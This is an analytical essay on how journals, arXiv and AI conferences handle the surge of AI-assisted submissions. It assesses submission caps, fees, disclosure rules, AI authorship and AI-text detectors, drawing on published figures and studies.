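The easiest checks to use are the hardest for some honest researchers to pass. Institutional login is common in Europe and the United States but not everywhere, and some researchers who have an institutional email address prefer a personal one because they change jobs often or work for several organisations. A publisher that required institutional accounts would block the most common frauds but, according to STM, would violate the principle that work from an established institution deserves no extra weight.

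The alternative routes reduce this problem, but they are more work for the people with the fewest resources. A professor at a large university signs in with one click, while an independent scholar may have to photograph a passport or wait for someone at the journal to call. Document services usually charge for each check, and the framework does not settle who should pay. A journal could spare most people the trouble by asking for strong proof only in risky cases, such as a reviewer the author suggested. If it treated every unaffiliated author as a risky case, it would restore the old advantage of authors at famous institutions.

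There is little evidence that any of these checks keeps bad submissions out. The case for them is strongest against fake reviewers and guest editors, because that fraud needs a false identity, but it rests on reasoning and on 12 publishers' educated guesses. In 2024 STM listed how to design pilots that could measure the effect as an open question, and most journals have yet to introduce a check whose effect could be measured. Identity checks can do little about the larger problem of weak papers from real people, and venues that faced it instead limited how much each person could submit.

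## Do submission limits and fees reduce the load?

A submission cap limits how many papers one person may submit in a period or to one event. It replaces the limit that the effort of writing used to set. Boboris explains in announcing arXiv's cap that moderators once had to restrain only the few people who went well above that limit.

Large AI conferences adopted caps before arXiv did. *Accept More, Reject Less* (Li, Song and Zhang, 2025) lists the per-author limits for 2025: 25 papers at CVPR, a computer vision conference; 10 at AAAI and 8 at IJCAI, which both cover AI in general; and 7 at KDD, a data-mining conference. Per-author caps do not limit the total number of submissions, and AAAI still received a record of about 29,000 for its 2026 conference.

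Venues have introduced several more rules since late 2025. The rules differ mainly in what they count, and that largely determines how people can get round them.

| Venue | Rule | What it counts | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, from October 2026 | Two new papers a month, three active at once | Papers a person submits | A co-author submits the paper |
| arXiv computer science, from October 2025 | Surveys and position papers only after peer review | Papers of a certain type | Post the paper elsewhere |
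| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers per author | Papers with a person's name on them | Leave a name off |
| ICLR 2027 | One paper per author if no author on it qualifies as a reviewer | Papers by newcomers | Add a qualified author |
| IJCAI-ECAI 2026 | 8 papers per author, and 100 dollars per paper unless none of its authors is on another submission | Papers with a person's name on them | Leave a name off |
| ICML 2026 | Related papers by the same author must cite and discuss each other | Overlap between papers | Give each paper different authors |

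### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, one person may submit up to two new papers to arXiv per calendar month and have up to three active, or still being processed, at once. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user who summarised the rule, adds that the count covers all subject categories, includes rejected papers and leaves out those that a co-author submitted. The limit on active papers dates from 2024. By itself it did little to slow someone whose papers were posted within days, since each posted paper made room for another. Now that there is also a monthly limit, it mostly affects people whose papers moderators have held over from an earlier month.

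According to Gault, individual moderators used to decide whose submissions to limit. With a fixed rule, they no longer have to make that decision and authors know the limit in advance, although arXiv can still ask a particular person to submit less.

Submissions rose 4.4 percent from September to October, reaching 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. They had been growing by 55 percent a year, and one more month at that pace would have brought about 41,900, close to October's total. Totals also vary with the academic calendar, so if October is normally much busier than September, a 4 percent rise could even be a slowdown. One month is therefore too little data to judge the cap, and a fair test would compare several months with the same months in earlier years.

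The cap's possible effect depends on how many people used to send more than two papers a month, which arXiv's totals do not show. If 500 people had each sent ten papers in September, the cap would have blocked 4,000 of them, a tenth of the month's submissions. If they had each sent three, it would have blocked 500, or about 1 percent.

With a limit of two papers each, at least 21,076 different people must have submitted to arXiv to reach October's total. Either heavy submitters had accounted for only a modest share of papers, or other people made up for most of the papers those submitters could no longer send.

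Some of those other people may have been their co-authors. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns to submit. A group of five can send ten papers a month without breaking any rule. This is harmless for a big experiment with many real results. Someone who produces papers in bulk can do the same with four willing friends, although any friend new to arXiv would need an endorsement first.

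The total is also a poor measure of how much work moderators have. A routine paper takes a minute or so, but one held for a closer look can take far longer, and CERN Courier reported rapid growth in the number of held papers. If the cap mainly stopped people whose papers tend to end up on hold, moderators could have less to do even as submissions rose. To find out, arXiv would have to compare the number of held papers, support tickets and waiting times before and after October.

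### Surveys and position papers

arXiv's earlier rule on computer science, which it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), limits the type of paper instead of the number. It requires peer review first for surveys, which summarise existing research, and for position papers, which argue for an opinion.

arXiv told 404 Media that it was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, most of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". Language models make this kind of paper especially easy to write, because it needs no new results. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules. Officially it had never accepted these papers as a matter of course, but moderators had let in those that were of scholarly interest and came from known researchers.

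The rule saves moderators time because proof of acceptance is much quicker to check than the quality of a fifty-page survey. But it can't have reduced arXiv's total submissions much. "Hundreds" of surveys means fewer than a thousand, and arXiv received about 26,000 submissions in September 2025, so even removing every survey would have cut the total by less than 4 percent. Over the next year the total grew by more than half.

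arXiv's rule also moves work to journals and conferences, which now have to review a survey before arXiv will post it. Some authors can skip this step by posting elsewhere. Soon after the change, the Stanford Digital Repository, run by the university's library, invited Stanford's computer scientists to post their surveys and position papers there. A paper in a university repository gets a permanent identifier but probably fewer readers than it would on arXiv, and researchers at institutions without a repository don't have that option.

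The delay is worst for position papers, which often respond to current developments. A warning about a new technology may be out of date by the time a journal has reviewed it. arXiv presumably judged that it would lose few valuable ones. Its other subject categories may adopt the rule if they see a similar rise.

### How many papers ICLR's quotas could remove

ICLR set two limits on submissions to its 2027 conference. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that lacks an eligible reciprocal reviewer. A reciprocal reviewer is an author who must review other people's papers as a condition of submitting, and to be eligible they need at least one accepted paper at one of 25 conferences and journals on ICLR's list. A newcomer who writes only with other newcomers can therefore submit only one paper.

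ICLR flags authors who are over its submission limit when they register their abstracts, some days before the full papers are due. If they are still over the limit at the final deadline, it rejects papers at random until everyone is within it.

The 20-paper quota affects very few people. According to ICLR, fewer than 0.2 percent of authors were on more than 20 papers in 2026. ICLR doesn't give the number of authors, but if there were 60,000, fewer than 120 were over the limit. Even if each had been five papers over and no two had shared a paper, the quota would have removed at most 600 of the 19,525 submissions, or about 3 percent.

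The real effect would probably be smaller. Li and colleagues simulated caps on the 11,672 papers in their data for ICLR 2025. A cap of 22 papers per author removed 89 papers and a cap of 19 removed 158, so a cap of 20 would have removed about 1 percent, equivalent to between 150 and 260 of the 2026 submissions. A cap of 10 removed 995 papers, or 8.5 percent, so a conference would need a much stricter limit than ICLR's to cut its load substantially.

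The quota for newcomers affects more papers. In 2026, 20 percent of submissions, or about 3,900 papers, had no qualified reviewer among their authors. About 40 percent of these, or 1,560, came from authors who had submitted several such papers. Because the quota lets each author keep one paper, it would have removed half of the 1,560, or 780, if each author had submitted two, and two-thirds, or 1,040, if each had submitted three.

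Together the two quotas would have removed 930 to 1,300 papers, or 5 to 7 percent of the total. ICLR's submissions grew 68 percent between 2025 and 2026, a pace that would have made up the reduction in five to seven weeks. ICLR reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each. With 5 to 7 percent fewer papers, the average would have been about 4. The actual drop would have been smaller, because ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the papers without a qualified reviewer anyway.

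These estimates describe 2026, and the quotas may do more in later years. ICLR's organisers had heard from other conferences that the number of papers without a qualified author was rising fast, and they expected many more for 2027. Calculations from past submissions also can't capture how a limit deters people from writing extra papers. ICLR is due to announce its decisions on the 2027 papers in December 2026 and has promised to share data about the results with other conferences.

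### A fee of 100 dollars

A fee charges for each paper but does not itself limit how many a person can submit. IJCAI, which held its 2026 conference jointly with the European conference ECAI, charged 100 dollars per submission. It waived the fee for what it called primary papers, on which no author appears on any other submission. IJCAI's *Important Dates* page also sets a strict limit of eight papers per author, so the fees on any one author's papers could not exceed 800 dollars.

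With the waiver, an author with one paper usually pays nothing, but adding a second paper brings the total to 200 dollars because the first loses its waiver too. Collaborators can also be affected. If a student's only paper is with a professor who is on a second paper, the student or the professor has to pay 100 dollars for the student's paper.

IJCAI's 100-dollar fee is small compared with the effort that used to deter weak submissions. If an author values a publication at 1,000 hours of work, a paper that takes 200 hours is worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is at least 1 in 5. When a paper takes two hours, a chance of 1 in 500 is enough. If the author values an hour at 50 dollars, the fee equals two more hours of work and raises that minimum only to 1 in 250. To bring it back to 1 in 5, IJCAI would have to charge about 9,900 dollars, which would shut out many honest researchers.

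A small fee could deter people who submit on a whim. Many who would spend two hours on a long shot may not want to enter their card details for it, and an author with several middling papers may send only the best. But while the fee is a minor expense for a well-funded laboratory, it is a serious one for a researcher on a low salary who has two good papers and no grant.

The fee revenue is perhaps the more promising part of the scheme. In its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), IJCAI says that as submissions rise, reviewers take less part in discussions and write fewer constructive reviews. It promises to spend all the proceeds on supporting reviewers who meet set standards, such as delivering on time. This could help attract reviewers, most of whom work unpaid, but the amounts are modest. Each paper gets at least two reviews, so the fee yields at most 50 dollars per review, or 10 dollars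 an hour for a review that takes the median five hours.

IJCAI promised to assess the results. A simple comparison with earlier years would be misleading, because the conference introduced the fee at the same time as it merged with another conference and made ORCID numbers compulsory. Earlier submission totals were also fairly flat, at 5,651 in 2024 and 5,404 in 2025 according to MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, while NeurIPS was growing quickly. It would be more useful to know how many papers qualified for the waiver, how many people withdrew a paper when asked to pay, and whether the withdrawn papers were weaker than those that remained.

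### Papers sliced thin

Salami slicing lets an author count one study as several publications. Suppose a researcher tests a method on four kinds of data and writes a paper on each. Each paper goes to different reviewers, who don't know who wrote it and haven't seen the other three, so all four may look new. Language models make slicing easier because they can reword the same introduction and method section within minutes.

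Conference caps hardly affect this slicing, since all of them allow four papers. arXiv's limit would cause only a short delay, because the slicer would have to spread the four papers over two months. Someone who uses the whole allowance can still post 24 papers a year.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, chose a rule that addresses overlap between papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, call large numbers of papers with small variations on a theme "thinly sliced contributions." Under the rule, all of an author's submissions to the conference count as earlier work. If two are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other, and the author must attach anonymous copies. A reviewer of one paper can then ask what it adds to the other.

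This makes more work for reviewers, who may have to look at two papers to judge one, and it relies on authors to admit the connection. Organisers could search for similar papers by the same person, but they would miss slices that a group had divided among members who each signed only one. As a penalty, ICML may reject every paper by the authors involved, even those co-authored by a group leader who knew nothing about the slicing. Group leaders therefore have a strong reason to read what their students submit.

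A small number of slices may also be legitimate. Researchers sometimes split a long project because a single paper would be too long to follow or a student needs a publication to graduate. ICML's approach allows this if they are open about it, whereas a cap counts a fourth slice the same as a fourth unrelated discovery.

### What caps cost co-authors

A limit on submissions per author also affects coauthors who are under the limit. Imagine a professor with 21 papers, each written with a different student who has no other submission. Under a limit of 20, one paper must be rejected, and a student loses their only submission. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) proves that with more than three authors, no procedure can always reject papers for one person's excess without harming someone else. The burden falls mostly on early-career researchers, who tend to have few submissions,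 while the people over the limit tend to be senior.

How a conference chooses which papers to reject can make this better or worse. Several conferences reject whatever an author registers after reaching the limit, so the student whose paper was registered last has it rejected. ICLR picks at random. Li and colleagues propose a method that rejects as few papers as possible. If two professors are each one paper over the limit and have written one paper together, rejecting that paper brings both within it, whereas a random choice may reject two. On eleven years of ICLR data, their method avoided up to 19 percent of the rejections. But it cannot protect the students on the shared paper, and because ICLR's cap removes so few papers, it would save a few dozen at most.

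Authors who agree among themselves before the deadline can drop their weakest paper, which is better than any of these procedures. But in a large group the professor usually decides. ICLR's organisers say that they can hardly imagine one person contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, and that they could have defended a much lower limit. They kept it high in the first year because junior researchers don't always control which papers their supervisor is on, and a stricter limit at short notice might have put those researchers at risk. Prolific authors had little to lose from the limit, since nobody had more than 20 papers accepted in 2026.

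### Newcomers and gift authorship

ICLR's other quota applies to people with no publication record at the 25 venues it counts. The conference's organisers admit that it will constrain some good researchers. A biologist with many publications may have none at those venues, and a doctoral student may have several sound papers waiting to be resubmitted after poor reviews.

At ICLR 2026, about 12 to 15 percent of the papers without a qualified author were accepted. If the 780 to 1,040 papers that the quota would have removed were typical of these, it would have kept out roughly 90 to 160 papers that reviewers would have accepted. The true loss should be smaller, because authors would normally drop their weakest papers and could send any paper kept out to the next conference a few months later. Still, the quota would do real harm to a small number of newcomers, while saving each reviewer a fraction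 of a review.

The organisers reply that leaving things as they are would burden the vast majority of submitters more, and that newcomers need good reviews as much as anyone. Their case is stronger if, as they expect, the group has grown quickly since 2026.

A newcomer with three papers can avoid the quota by adding a qualified researcher to two of them. Researchers already had a reason for gift authorship, which means listing someone who did not contribute, because a famous name might help a paper at a journal where editors see who wrote it. Now they also have a reason to list a little-known researcher who has one accepted paper.

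The two quotas are meant to work together. Without the limit of 20, one experienced person could lend their name to hundreds of papers. Under the limit, someone with four papers of their own can lend it to 16 others. ICLR also requires each paper to supply a reviewer if any of its authors is qualified, so a gift author takes on some reviewing. But anyone on three or more papers must review at least six, and further gift authorships don't raise that minimum.

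Apart from that, ICLR relies on senior researchers to refuse such arrangements and on people to report them by email. Its organisers say they are also watching for them. They could look for qualified authors who appear alongside many unconnected newcomers, since OpenReview holds all the names. ICML's threat to reject all of an author's papers may be a better deterrent, because anyone who sold their name to a stranger would risk having their own papers rejected if the stranger was dishonest.

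### Is it fair to ration papers by moderators' time?

Avasthi objects to arXiv's cap mainly because it is unrelated to how much good research people are doing. Avasthi argues that AI removed the old practical ceiling on writing and that arXiv is restoring it by policy, "sizing it to the volunteer moderator time it has". A scientist who gets a sound result every few days must hold most of them back, just like someone who generates junk. Because rejected papers count toward the cap, a mistaken rejection also uses up half of an author's monthly allowance.

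Counting rejected papers toward the limit makes sense because moderators have to read them. If only accepted papers counted, somebody could submit 50 bad ones a month and never reach the limit. But the rule makes a wrong rejection more harmful than before, and arXiv's moderators have sometimes rejected work that later passed peer review.

arXiv's defenders can answer that moderators' time was already limiting what appeared. When papers arrive faster than moderators can check them, everyone waits, as Dietterich complained. Under the cap the heaviest submitters give way first, which seems fairer than making everybody queue. Since most researchers never write two papers in a month, few of them will notice.

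The disagreement is about what kind of papers the cap blocks. The cap does science little harm if most of them come from people who submit whatever a chatbot produces, but it holds back results that others could use if many come from researchers who now work several times faster. Nobody outside arXiv can tell which is closer to the truth. arXiv could find out by sampling people who reached the limit and checking how often moderators had rejected or held their earlier papers.

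Fast researchers can also combine several results into one larger paper. ICLR similarly urges experienced authors to be more ambitious and send their "slow science" instead of projects that now take them half as long. That advice suits a conference that selects the most important work better than it suits a preprint server. People post preprints to share findings quickly, and a result is of little use to others while it is held back for a larger paper.

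arXiv could instead give a larger allowance to people whose papers moderators rarely reject. This would answer much of Avasthi's complaint, but it would favour established authors and create more decisions for arXiv to make and defend. The flat limit has the advantage of being simple, and Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what it should expect of authors who use advanced AI.

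## Do authors disclose their AI use when the rules require it?

Most journals have responded to AI with a disclosure rule, which requires authors or reviewers to state how they used it. The rule is meant to let editors and readers know what the AI did and to keep a person responsible for the result. Unlike a submission cap, which applies to every paper however the author wrote it, a disclosure rule doesn't limit how much anyone submits.

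### From bans to disclosure

Less than a month after ChatGPT's release, a paper appeared with the chatbot as its lead author. Most scientific publishers soon announced they would not accept chatbots as authors, according to *Scientists Increasingly Using AI to Help Write Papers*. In January 2023 *Science* went further and banned all AI-written text. That November it lifted the ban for authors who declare their AI use, a condition *Nature* had set from the start.

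The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, says in *Authorship and AI tools* that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. People who use one must describe the use in the methods section or a similar place, and they are responsible for the whole paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) took the same position in 2023. In January 2026, it expanded its guidance on AI and gave it a separate section (ICMJE, 2026).

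Most leading journals now require authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the rules of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 did not mention AI, 27 banned it and 2 allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

Journals agree less about what authors may do with AI. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 77 of 97 neurology journals with AI rules let authors generate content with AI. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* found that, of 84 endocrinology journals with such rules, 22 allowed this and 38 forbade it.

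ICLR's disclosure rule for its 2026 conference was unusually broad. Authors had to declare any use of a language model, including for ideas, code and analysis, both in the paper and on the submission form. The organisers accepted that a model might produce an entire piece of research, but still required a human author to take responsibility for it. Authors who broke the rule risked desk rejection.

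SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, made disclosure part of an effort to keep papers out. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators and write a policy. Its director, Philip Cohen, says in a post excerpted by Price (2026) that the policy's aims include honest disclosure, less AI-generated content and less work for moderators. He is happy for some authors to go elsewhere, for instance to aiXiv, a server that accepts papers written by language models. An ICLR author who admitted that AI wrote the whole paper could still have it reviewed. SocArXiv might reject a paper after the same admission, so a dishonest author has more reason to lie there.

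### How many authors comply

The share of authors who declare AI use ranges from one in a thousand to about half, depending on the field, the year and how a venue asks.

| Papers | Period | Where authors declared AI use | Share that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers in many fields | Since 2023 | Methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% |
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | Compulsory question at submission | 3.3% |
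| Submissions to BMJ journals | April to November 2024 | Compulsory question at submission | 5.7% |
| Submissions to cancer research journals (AACR) | January to June 2025 | Compulsory declaration to the journal | 9% |
| Mathematics preprints on arXiv | August 2026 | Statement in the paper | 25% |
| Preprints in two arXiv mathematics categories | 14 to 18 September 2026 | Statement in the paper | 40% |

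The lowest figure comes from He and Bu, who searched 75,172 published papers and found 76 declarations. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in early 2025. They estimate that one paper declared AI use for every 40 that showed signs of it. This ratio is rough because they divided an estimated proportion of AI content by a proportion of papers. They also searched only the methods and acknowledgements, while some journals ask for the declaration in a cover letter or the submission system, where readers never see it.

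Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. Since about 70 percent of all the journals had one, the policies seem to have made little difference to disclosure. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) likewise reports that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals with and without a rule.

He and Bu's other main result is that AI text in abstracts grew just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one, based on estimates from 5.2 million papers. This is weaker evidence against the rules than it sounds, because almost all the journals that require disclosure allow AI for writing and editing, so there was no reason to expect use to fall. He and Bu also had no dates for the policies, so a journal that adopted one in December 2024 counts as having had it all along, which could hide a real effect.

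Authors declare AI use more often when a journal asks them directly. Since 2023, JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, has required authors to answer a question about AI use. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that 4.2 percent of authors declared AI use in May 2025. That was about ten times the rate He and Bu found in published papers a few months earlier, although the fields differ and many submissions are never published. The rate was 5.97 percent by October 2025, when a longer version of the study ended, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a repost of a news report on the JAMA and BMJ studies. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA study, still called AI use "absolutely underreported".

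The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) provides the most direct test, because it can compare authors' declarations with a detector's results in the same journals. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted from 2021 to 2024. It flagged 23 percent of those from 2024 and almost none from before ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 25 percent of authors had disclosed their AI use, although AACR required it, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36 percent of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors declared AI use in 9 percent of all submissions. Even if the detector flagged every declared paper, three-quarters of the flagged papers had no declaration.

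That is good evidence that most AI use goes undeclared, but it doesn't prove that most of these authors knowingly broke a rule. The software cannot distinguish text that AI wrote from text that AI translated or edited, and some authors may have thought they did not need to declare editing.

### Why authors keep quiet

Authors have some excuse for being confused about what they must disclose. According to *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026), many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks grammar and spelling. A chatbot that corrects a clumsy sentence is arguably both editing and checking grammar. For its meeting abstracts, AACR (2025) likens AI revision and translation to ordinary editing services, and requires a closing disclosure sentence when AI produces new text. The publisher John Benjamins'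 *AI policy* permits some uses without disclosure and forbids others even if the author discloses them.

Editors see the results of this confusion. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* draws on interviews with editors of health professions education journals. Most expected authors to name the tool, say what they used it for and take responsibility for the text, but authors often left something out or put it in the wrong place. One editor had yet to see a statement in the methods section, where the journal suggested putting it. Disclosure statements are rare in this field too. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports them in 51 of 2,046 papers, or 2.5 percent.

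Authors may also worry that disclosure will bring harsher reviews and damage their reputation, as He and Bu suggest. Matsubara describes a fear that an editor might mark down a polished paper if its author admits using AI, or wonder why the author of a paper in awkward English didn't use it.

Experiments outside peer review support the fear that people are penalized for disclosing AI use. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, analysts and others who had used AI in their work. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed it than in those who did not, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use. Li, Liang, Peng and Yin (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, had people rate essays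 and stories. Raters gave lower marks on average when they learned that AI had helped, especially if it had generated new content. None of the participants in either study was reviewing research, so the size of any penalty at a journal is unknown.

The evidence from journals is harder to interpret. At JAMA Network, manuscripts rejected or withdrawn before review were more likely to declare AI use than those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. Editors could be penalizing disclosure, or authors with weak papers could be using AI more. At AACR, editors were substantially more likely to reject a paper before review if it was flagged for AI text. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) calls this a bias against "stated AI usage", but the AACR study measured detected text, and most flagged papers had no disclosure. In most cases, editors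 must therefore have been reacting to something else, such as weak research or machine-like prose. A journal could settle whether disclosure itself hurts a paper's chances by showing authors' statements to a random half of its reviewers.

Finally, authors who say nothing run little risk. Perlis told MedPage Today that journals "simply have to trust authors to be honest". Suppose that a paper has a 30 percent chance of acceptance, that declaring AI use lowers this to 27 percent, and that an author caught hiding it faces certain rejection. Hiding it then gives the author better odds of acceptance as long as the chance of being caught is below one in ten. A journal can give authors more reason to declare by catching more people, or by convincing authors that a declaration won't count against them.

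### Mathematicians started to disclose

The share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* put the share at about half of new papers by late November.

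For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, the mathematician De Bie (2026) checked by hand all 152 new preprints in two arXiv categories during one week in September. In 53, authors said they had used AI for the mathematics. In 8, they had used it only for things like language or figures, in 6 they said they had used none, and 85 had no statement. De Bie then wrote to every paper's authors, asking for a statement or commenting on the existing one, and received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement in the next revision, though some refused to say which model they had used.

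These counts can't show how much of the rise came from authors being more open about AI and how much from their using it more. Much of it must reflect models that became able to prove theorems. But these mathematicians had more to declare than most doctors did. About two-thirds of the declarations at JAMA Network were for correcting or refining language, whereas 53 of the 61 mathematics papers that declared AI use had used it for the mathematics. An author who conceals that a machine found a key step is claiming an idea that isn't their own, and most mathematicians would consider that worse than hiding a grammar check. Declaring a machine's help with a proof may also be less risky, because readers can check the proof regardless of how it was found.

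Mathematicians disclosed their AI use largely without enforcement. De Bie reports that Springer will require AI statements for all new submissions only by the end of 2026. Some mathematicians, including Kretschmer in *On AI Disclosures* (2026), want detailed statements to be compulsory everywhere. The essay opens with an example that names the model and lists each task it did, even recalling words that Kretschmer could define but not remember.

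### Who gets the credit

If authors may say that AI proved a paper's main theorem, it is less clear why they are listed as its authors. In February 2026, four physicists posted a paper that listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a fifth author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *What does generative AI mean for science?* OpenAI has since signed mathematics papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, according to Quanta.

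The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, issued in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, starts from the principle that results belong to specific authors, who take credit for them and responsibility for their correctness. Its signatories also object that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) similarly argues that software that does research independently cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. Pennock concludes that the people who use it must supervise it, disclose what it did and answer questions about the result.

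COPE's reasons for excluding AI apply to Claude but not to OpenAI, because a company can own copyright, declare a conflict of interest and correct a paper. When critics accused OpenAI of failing to credit earlier work, a spokesperson told Scientific American (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of its results. But readers cannot tell from a company's name which person understands the proof. Companies also gain from making their models look impressive. Fournier-Facio, one of the critics, said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the exaggeration.

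The blog Computational Complexity (2026) points out that mathematicians cite the people whose work they rely on and don't add them as authors. This suggests a workable compromise for models that anyone can use, in which the people who answer for the paper sign it and state which steps the model found. Readers would get an accurate account of the work, and no machine would be responsible for it. The compromise works less well when a company runs its own unreleased model, because outsiders can't check how much the company's staff contributed.

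### What a disclosure rule is good for

Disclosure rules do little to reduce the load on reviewers. Someone who submits ten machine-written papers can truthfully declare AI use in all of them. The rules are more useful for directing attention and punishing lies.

A good disclosure statement helps reviewers decide what to check. De Bie recommends that authors name the model, the section or theorem they used it on, and whether they used it to explore, prove or check. If authors say that AI wrote the analysis code, a reviewer can ask how they tested it. A statement like "We used ChatGPT to improve the manuscript" is of little help, and almost a third of the BMJ authors who declared AI use didn't even name the tool. Perlis also sees disclosure as useful because it makes authors consider, at least for a moment, that they are responsible for everything in the paper.

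Disclosure rules also give editors grounds for sanctions. Knowledgespeak's *COPE issues revised retraction guidelines addressing paper mills and third-party involvement* reports that the guidelines list undisclosed AI use among the kinds of misrepresentation that justify retracting a paper. Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing* describes a paper in *Surfaces and Interfaces* whose introduction began with a chatbot's offer of "a possible introduction for your topic". The journal later retracted it, partly because undisclosed AI use breached its policy and partly because of duplicated text and images.

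Journals should require every author to state whether they used AI. An author who omits an optional statement may have forgotten it, but a false "no" is a claim that an editor can disprove and act on without having to show that the research is bad.

ICLR's experience shows how much enforcing a disclosure rule depends on proof. ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers that used language models extensively without disclosing it. Because detection software makes mistakes, the organisers used it only to choose papers for a closer look, and they acted only when an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. This protected honest authors, but the same evidence would have justified rejection without any disclosure rule, and an author who hid AI use but checked the paper carefully was unlikely to be caught.

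Editors could also make it less risky to disclose AI use by withholding declarations from reviewers until they have submitted their scores, except where a reviewer needs the information to check the work. At JAMA Network, authors in countries where English is not an official language declared AI use more often than others. If reviewers mark down papers that declare it, the penalty falls most heavily on those authors, and authors who use AI without declaring it avoid the penalty.

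## Can AI-text detectors enforce a rule fairly?

Authors who break a rule on AI use seldom admit it, so a venue that wants to enforce one needs another way to find them. AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, and the best ones now almost never flag prose written without AI. But most venues allow some uses of AI, and detectors are much worse at telling permitted help from forbidden help.

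### How a detector scores a paper

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was, since language models tend to pick likely words. Other detectors, such as the commercial detector Pangram, learn the difference between human and AI writing from large collections of both.

By default, Pangram 3.3.2 splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags the window if that probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows flagged.

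A score of 100 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI wrote every word. A paper of 6,000 words has 20 windows of 300 words. If a chatbot wrote half of each window, and that was enough to trigger a flag, the paper would score 100 percent. If it wrote only 30 words in each, the score would probably be zero, although AI wrote a tenth of the paper. The score comes close to the true share only when the AI text sits in solid blocks. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer describes dozens of trials in which texts spliced from human and AI writing all came back as either 100 percent human or 100 percent AI. A text that fits in one window can only get one of those two scores.

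The result also depends on which labels count. Pangram can label text as AI-assisted as well as AI-generated. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) counts every window that Pangram did not label human, so light assistance is counted the same as full generation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled them "AI", but the error rate was much higher when "mixed" labels were also counted. A venue therefore has to decide which labels count as a flag before it can quote an error rate.

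### The position papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers. In 2026 the track's chairs required each paper to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. In the June post announcing the consequences (NeurIPS, 2026), the chairs explain that they saw little benefit to the field in AI-written arguments. Such text is often slick but can stray from what its authors meant, and reviewers then have to check it.

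The chairs ran Pangram on 969 submissions, and 273 of them, or 28.2 percent, scored 100 percent. This was far more than they had expected, so they checked the software on papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing that publishes similar work. None of 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, scored 50 percent or more. Among NeurIPS's own position papers from 2025, 8.2 percent scored 100 percent. These comparisons support the chairs' view that AI use had risen sharply. But with only 159 papers, the false positive rate (the share of compliant papers that a test wrongly flags) could still be as high as about 2 percent. The 2022 papers also could not have been polished with ChatGPT, which the 2026 rule allowed, so they do not show how often Pangram wrongly flags papers that were.

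Another worry was that a small amount of AI text might be enough to flag a 300-word window. The chairs tried windows of about 100 and 50 words on ten position papers generated by ChatGPT, all of which had scored 100 percent with the default windows. With 100-word windows, the average score was 91 percent and seven papers scored at least 90. With 50-word windows, the average was 62 percent and no paper reached 90. The chairs chose 100 words, accepting that they would miss some AI-written papers in order to get more precise scores. The share of submissions scoring at least 90 percent fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent.

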